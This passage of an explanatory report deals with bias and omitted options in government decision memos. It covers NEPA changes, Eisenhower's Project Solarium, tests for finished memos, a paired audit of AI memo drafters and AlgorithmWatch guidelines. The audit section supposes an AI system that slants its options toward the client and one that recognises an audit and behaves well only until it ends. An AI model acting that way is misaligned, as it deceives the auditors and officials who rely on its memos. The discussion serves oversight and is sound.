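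The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) then finalized the repeal of the government-wide regulations, which dated from 1978. The statute still requires agencies to study feasible alternatives, but they now rely on their own procedures to do so. In February 2026 the Interior Department rescinded over 80 per cent of its NEPA regulations and moved its policies to a handbook, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

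On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which aims to speed up construction. It weakens several major environmental laws, according to *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (Treisman, 2026). *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, by ENR and EPW Democrats on two Senate committees, includes two of its provisions. Transport projects with less than $10 million of federal money no longer count as major federal actions, so they don't need review. People can challenge a review in court only if they took part in the comment period, so someone who thinks of a missing option a month later will be too late.

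### Project Solarium

President Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953 with officials divided over how to deal with the Soviet Union. Smith, Clayton and Bray (2025), in *Project Solarium*, describe how he made them compete. Eisenhower and two senior advisers chose three strategies:

- contain Soviet influence without direct confrontation, as the previous administration had done
- draw a line and respond with force if the Soviets crossed it
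- push Soviet power back, for instance out of Eastern Europe

A panel of experts wrote precise instructions for three teams of about seven people, and each team built the case for one strategy. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, wanted them to work "in the same spirit that an advocate works up a case". The diplomat George Kennan, who had long argued for containment, led the team defending it. All the teams started from the same documents and had a little over six weeks.

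The teams presented their cases to Eisenhower one after another on 16 July. He ruled out anything that would cost too much, lose the support of allies or raise the risk of general war. He kept containment as the basis of his policy, took note of ideas from the other teams, and issued a secret directive in October.

Project Solarium's method guards against officials who put far more work into their favourite plan than into its rivals. Each strategy had a team assigned to make the strongest case for it, so none was a straw man. Eisenhower chose the mildest of the three, so the middle option gained no visible advantage from its position. But the method does little to prevent advisers from leaving out options, because Eisenhower and his advisers had fixed the list before the teams began.

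Smith and colleagues credit the project with clarifying trade-offs and winning officials' acceptance of the result. But nobody knows what Eisenhower would have chosen after reading an ordinary memo, and he built on the policy he had inherited. In 2018 Congress created a Cyberspace Solarium Commission on the same model. James Andrew Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that the original did better partly because it served one powerful reader who knew the subject well.

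Smith and colleagues, a team of civil servants on a fellowship at Oxford, want Britain to try the method on one or two major questions first. They leave open whether it needs secrecy and whether it suits domestic policy, where leaders have less control. Three teams of seven working for six weeks also use more than 120 weeks of staff time, which is too much for a decision about road repairs. A mayor could instead ask three officials to spend a day each arguing for a different option, but their plans would be less detailed.

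### Four tests for a finished memo

The minister who received the three flood memos could have challenged each of them without knowing anything about sea defences.

**Asking what the drafter excluded and why** would expose the memo that left out the repair and the marsh, unless the drafter lied or had never thought of them. The fault-tree experiments showed that general suspicion is much less useful. It is better to ask what else would keep homes dry, since Siebert and Keeney found that prompts about objectives help people think of options. The decision-maker should also ask who added each criterion, which would draw attention to the three-year deadline in the third memo.

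**A second drafter lists options before seeing the first list.** This helps catch options the first drafter forgot, and it keeps his list from limiting what the second one thinks of. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many options both missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one official lists six options and another lists five, with three in common. The second official found half of the first one's options, so perhaps his five are about half of all the options. That would make ten in total, and the two lists contain eight between them, so about two are still missing. If the officials trained together, they will tend to think of the same options, and the estimate will be too low.

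**A memo should state outcomes as both gains and losses.** For the higher wall, it should say that 600 households stay dry and 300 flood. Druckman's experiments with opposite wordings support this test, but in Chick and colleagues' results the framing effect persisted even after people had learned the information each wording left out. Discussion is no substitute for the test if everyone in the room has read the same wording. If the minister prefers the wall under one description and the marsh under the other, she at least learns that she has no settled view about the gamble.

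**A decision-maker can regroup the categories.** She can split the row called "major works" into its four plans, or ask for a budget with the lines merged and divided differently. If her answer changes, the grouping was influencing it. There is good evidence that grouping matters, but experiments have mostly compared people who saw different groupings. They provide little evidence on whether someone who sees both will correct for the effect or just settle on a figure halfway between.

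Legislators have made little use of such techniques. *Strengthening Environmental Decision Making through Legislation* found that EU and Dutch law on environmental assessment had too few safeguards against bias, and that the number in Dutch law had fallen over time.

### A paired audit of an AI drafter

An AI system can draft many memos on the same problem without remembering the earlier ones. In a paired audit, an auditor runs each problem twice and changes one thing between runs, such as the wording of the request, the model or the interested party. She then counts the options that appear in only one of the two memos.

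Suppose she writes descriptions of 20 coastal towns. For each town she requests one memo on behalf of a building contractor and another on behalf of a conservation charity, with every other word the same. She gets these invented results:

| Option | In both memos | Only in the contractor's | Only in the charity's | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the sea wall | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore the salt marsh | 6 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
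| Move the residents inland | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The marsh appears in 15 of the charity's memos and seven of the contractor's. In ten pairs, only one of the two memos listed it, and in nine of those pairs it was the charity's. If the client made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

The auditor should still repeat the test on new towns. If she checks six options and varies three things, she makes 18 comparisons, and about one of them could pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance. The system may have a defensible reason for the difference, such as assuming that a contractor wants something to build, but a minister who reads only the contractor's memo would still want to know about the difference.

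The audit would miss the most serious gap in the table, which is relocation. It is absent from all 40 memos, whoever the client is, so the auditor will notice only if it is on her own list. Trying other models helps only if one of them suggests it. She would also miss a slant in tone, because a memo that dismisses the marsh in half a sentence still counts as listing it.

Rare slants are hard to catch too. If a system wrongly drops the marsh from one memo in 100, a test of 40 memos has only about a one in three chance of including at least one such memo. More runs would solve this, but they would not catch a system that recognises an audit and behaves well until it is over.

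### AlgorithmWatch's guidelines for officials

Officials can do a small version of this audit by hand. Helming and Marsh published the guidelines *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* for AlgorithmWatch in 2026 because they found that existing advice seldom went beyond checking a chatbot's facts and obvious biases. They ask officials to treat every answer as a first draft that reflects choices the officials did not make, and to show how they challenged or accepted those choices.

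For each piece of work that a chatbot might influence, one named person is responsible and another checks the work. The responsible person keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what she accepted and which other options or framings she considered. From time to time, the whole team reviews a sample of these records and notes recurring omissions.

The guidelines include two swap tests. An official can repeat a prompt with a different audience or concern and see whether the recommendation changes. She can also ask the chatbot to judge the same argument with and without its source named. When several colleagues get similar answers, Helming and Marsh advise treating the similarity as a shared influence rather than agreement.

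In the fictional example, an official preparing a brief on traffic writes down the main interests and trade-offs before she opens the chatbot, then marks everything she adds afterwards. Her manager later asks outside experts for their own proposals before showing them the department's. Both steps resemble the test with a second drafter. There is some reason to prefer this order to a warning, because in the experiments on writing assistants, warned writers still drifted towards the assistant's opinion. The team in the example also finds that retailers and disability groups come up only when someone asks about them.

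Helming and Marsh report no trial of the guidelines, so nobody knows how many omissions they would catch. The person who checks the record can see which challenges her colleague made, but not an option that neither the colleague nor the chatbot thought of. Helming and Marsh also want checkers to send back any work that arrives without a record, even under time pressure, but the mayor may decide that she cannot wait if a closed bridge is costing the town $2 million a week.
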